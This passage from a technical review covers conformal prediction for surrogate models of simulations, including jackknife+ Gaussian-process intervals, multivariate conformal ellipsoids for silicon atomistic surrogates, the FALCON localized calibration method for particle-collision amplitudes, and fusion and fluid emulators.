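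J+GP did no better than the GP at the 90% level, which is odd for a method calibrated on 800 runs. Jaber and colleagues point out that J+GP guarantees only 80% coverage at this level, and that a proper check would average over many splits of the data. But they also note that the jackknife+'s coverage rarely falls between its guaranteed and nominal levels, so an unlucky split seems a better explanation than the weaker guarantee. With 800 training runs and 200 test runs, chance alone gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, so 84.5% is a little over two standard deviations below 90%. All five methods were tested on the same 200 runs, and an unusually hard set would have lowered the coverage of every one.

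The widths support this explanation. At the 90% level, J+GP gave narrower intervals than the GP (1.51 against 1.63), so over 90% of the 800 leave-one-out errors fell inside the GP's own 90% intervals. Fewer than 90% of the 200 test runs did, but that is a smaller sample. At 99%, the GP's intervals were too narrow for both the leave-one-out errors and the test runs. The GP was probably about right at 90% and clearly overconfident at 99%, much as it was for the houses and cars.

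If the split was unlucky, the good coverage of J-minmax-GP came partly from its wider intervals. The same paper tests it on four formulas, where its nominal 90% intervals with this kernel covered 94% to 98.5% of the outputs. An engineer who used it on another 200 runs of the clogging code should expect it to cover more than 90% of the outputs.

More surprisingly, the widths of the plain jackknife-minmax intervals correlated much more strongly with the surrogate's errors than the GP's standard deviation did (0.61 against 0.28). The other two kernels gave 0.65 against 0.35 and 0.67 against 0.46. The plain version doesn't use the GP's standard deviation, and its width varies only with the gap between the highest and lowest leave-one-out predictions.

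A short formula suggests why this gap is informative. If the hyperparameters stay fixed, removing run i changes the GP's prediction at x by

m(x) − m₋ᵢ(x) = wᵢ(x) · eᵢ

where wᵢ(x) is the weight that run i has in the prediction at x, and eᵢ is its leave-one-out error. If a run has a weight of 0.3 at x and the other runs mispredict it by 2, leaving it out moves the prediction by 0.6. The gap is therefore large near runs that the surrogate predicts badly from their neighbours. The GP's standard deviation can't reflect this, because the outputs affect it only through the hyperparameters.

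The advantage depends on having enough runs. With 800 training runs, the jackknife-minmax also beat the GP on a two-input formula (correlation of 0.88 against 0.51) and a three-input formula (0.69 against 0.45). On two other formulas, with ten inputs and about 450 runs, the two methods were practically equal. In a sparse design, the neighbouring runs are probably too far from x to indicate the error there.

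For the clogging code, though, the gap averaged only about 0.4 out of a total width of 1.76, so the intervals were widest in the right places, but only slightly. Using the gap as the denominator of a normalised score would give it a larger effect, but Jaber and colleagues did not try this.

They recommend comparing conformal widths when choosing a kernel, since Q² can't distinguish between good candidates. On the clogging code, the 90% J+GP intervals had average widths of 2.31, 1.52 and 1.51, from the roughest kernel to the smoothest. These widths rule out the roughest kernel but don't distinguish between the other two.

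### From atomic energies to material properties

The studies so far predict a single number. Materials scientists often want a quantity that combines several predictions, such as the difference between two energies. Errors can cancel in such a difference, and separate intervals for each prediction don't account for this.

Katharine Fisher and colleagues examined the problem in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, published as a preprint in September 2026. Their surrogates are GP models that replace quantum-mechanical calculations of the energy of a silicon crystal and the force on each atom. A GP predicts covariances as well as variances, so they built these into the score. For d predictions with true values Y, predicted means μ and predicted covariance matrix Σ, the score is

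s = √( (Y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Y − μ) / d )

For one prediction, the score is the usual normalised error. For several, the outputs whose score is at most the conformal quantile form an ellipsoid, which is thin in the directions where errors tend to cancel under the GP.

Suppose a GP predicts two energies, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.95. The difference between the energies then has a standard deviation of only 0.32. One way to cover both energies with at least 90% probability is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each a 95% interval. Each margin is then 1.96, so the intervals allow an error of up to 3.92 in the difference. If the GP is right, the 90% ellipse limits that error to 0.68. An interval calibrated for the difference alone would have a margin of 0.52.

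The ellipsoid's guarantee also holds for any linear combination of the predictions, because whenever the ellipsoid contains the true vector, its image contains the true combination. But the image is wider than necessary, especially when many predictions are combined into few results. For 24 energies combined into one number, the 90% ellipsoid gives an interval of 5.8 standard deviations on each side, where 1.645 would be enough. Scoring the derived quantity directly avoids the extra width but requires a new calibration for each quantity.

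Their first experiment predicted a crystal's energy together with the forces on all its atoms, between 49 and 385 numbers at a time. They trained on 200 crystals, calibrated on 120 and tested on 80. The ellipsoids contained the whole vector at the nominal rate and covered nearly every individual number. Separate intervals covered individual numbers at the nominal rate but, at the lower nominal levels, almost never covered a whole vector. Neither is ideal for someone who can tolerate a few misses among 385 numbers, so they also used conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the chance of any miss. It gave high coverage of individual numbers with smaller sets than the separate intervals.

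The second experiment propagated the prediction sets to silicon's elastic constants, which describe how stiffly the crystal resists deformation. One route strains a crystal in several ways and combines 24 predicted energies, and the other combines 12 predicted stresses. Averaged over 100 random draws of the data, the ellipsoids reached their nominal coverage by both routes, while separate intervals without a correction fell well short. The Bonferroni correction worked for the stresses, but for the energies its coverage stopped rising at high levels, where the intervals already covered every calibration case and couldn't widen further. Where the correction worked, the ellipsoids were consistently smaller than the corrected sets.

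The gain was smaller in the third experiment, on the energy needed to remove one atom from a crystal. All the methods had coverage above the target level. Intervals scored directly on this energy were the narrowest, but uncorrected separate intervals were only slightly wider. The Bonferroni intervals were up to 2.3 times as wide.

Most of Fisher and colleagues' discussion covers two problems that would arise in any chain of simulations. One is that their calibration and test groups are not exchangeable. To predict an elastic constant, the surrogate evaluates 24 slightly deformed versions of one crystal. Repeating this for every calibration crystal would take too many quantum-mechanical runs, so they calibrated on random groups of 24 unrelated crystals. Errors are therefore more strongly correlated in the test groups than in the calibration groups, and in their synthetic experiments this made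 the ellipsoids too large.

The other problem lowers coverage. The conformal step accounts only for the surrogate's errors in energies and stresses, but the derived quantity also contains errors from finite-difference derivatives and from using the surrogate to move the atoms to their resting positions. The reference values come from a separate calculation with its own approximations. When the team used a larger crystal or a smaller finite-difference step, coverage fell partly or entirely below the nominal level.

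They conclude that their good results probably reflect a balance between influences that raise coverage and others that lower it. Good coverage after several processing steps is therefore weak evidence that each step is sound, and changing any step could upset the balance. If a team can run the whole chain even 20 or 30 times, calibrating on errors in the final quantity seems safer, because those errors include the effect of every approximation.

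### Collisions that are right on average and wrong in the tail

Particle physicists can run their simulators enough times to measure coverage region by region. Dubey and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the amplitude (a number that determines how likely a collision outcome is) for collisions that produce a Z boson and one gluon. They used 300,000 simulated collisions for training and validation, 5,000 for calibration and 600,000 for testing. The typical relative error was about one part in 100,000. One network predicted a standard deviation with each amplitude, much as a GP does, and another predicted quantiles.

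Most collisions have a low invariant mass, a measure of the energy shared by the particles produced. The first network's 68% intervals were far too wide for these collisions, covering 100% of the amplitudes below about 200 GeV. Above 600 GeV, where there were few training examples, coverage fell below 50% in parts of the range.

Conformal calibration corrected the overall coverage exactly but made coverage in the tail worse. The bulk of the collisions determined the conformal quantile, and the network overestimated its uncertainty there, so calibration shrank the intervals everywhere. Suppose that 95% of collisions lie in a bulk where the reported standard deviation is twice the real one, and 5% in a tail where it is half the real one. The network's 68% intervals then cover 95% of the bulk and 38% of the tail. To bring the overall coverage down to 68%, calibration has to cut every width nearly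 in half, which reduces coverage to 70% in the bulk and 21% in the tail. Dividing the errors by the reported standard deviation doesn't prevent this, because that standard deviation is too large in the bulk and too small in the tail. Scores based on predicted quantiles had the same problem at high mass.

Their remedy, called FALCON, has three steps:

1. Choose ten windows along the mass range, simulate 100 fresh collisions in each and find the conformal quantile for each window.
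2. Interpolate between the ten quantiles, which gives a correction at every mass.
3. Build this correction into the score, for instance by dividing each normalised error by it, and calibrate as usual on the 5,000 separate collisions.

The third step restores the marginal guarantee because the calibration collisions are not used to shape the correction. The fresh collisions don't have to follow the distribution of the queries, so a researcher can place them where training data are scarce, which is possible with a simulator but usually not with observational data.

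FALCON's coverage stayed close to 68% up to a mass of about 800 GeV, above which there were too few test collisions to measure it precisely. Its coverage was also close to nominal at levels from 10% to 90%. The two-gluon problem was harder, and the networks were about ten times less accurate on it. The quantile network's own coverage there fell below 20% at high mass, while FALCON's mostly stayed within 10 percentage points of the nominal level.

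With windows only along the mass range, the method does not correct errors that depend on the scattering angle. Dubey and colleagues tried windows in both variables and got worse results. They attribute this to fluctuations from the interpolation, since the quantile network already handled the angle well. The two-variable version had no window above about 1,100 GeV, and coverage dropped there. Local coverage fluctuated with only ten fresh collisions per window, and using more than 100 brought no further gain.

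A thousand extra runs are impractical for a code that takes a day per run. A smaller version, such as three windows of 20 runs each, might be feasible if an engineer already suspects that coverage varies with one particular input. At the 90% level, the coverage in each window would have a standard deviation of about 6 points across calibration sets, so this could correct a region where coverage is 50% but not one where it is 85%.

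### Fusion and fluids

Location-dependent intervals don't always differ much in practice. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models with Application to an Inertial Confinement Fusion Emulator* (October 2026) studies surrogates for experiments that compress a small fuel capsule. It compares constant intervals, intervals scaled by the spread of 30 networks and a new adaptive method on two measures of how unevenly the capsule is driven. All three reached their target coverage. The scaled and adaptive intervals were about equally narrow on average, and both kept stable coverage across different input regions. The adaptive intervals were slightly narrower where data were scarce, but that is an improvement only if coverage holds up in those regions, where it is hardest to measure.

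Greenbury and colleagues calibrated fluid emulators that predict 100 steps ahead, dividing each error by the spread of an ensemble of predictions. They counted calibration data in whole simulated trajectories, which is sensible because neighbouring grid points in one simulation share much of their error, so thousands of them contain far less information than the same number of independent runs. They warn that the number of trajectories their four data sets needed is not a general recommendation. Their coverage figures average over all grid points and all 100 steps, so intervals that are too wide early in a forecast could hide others that are too narrow near its end.
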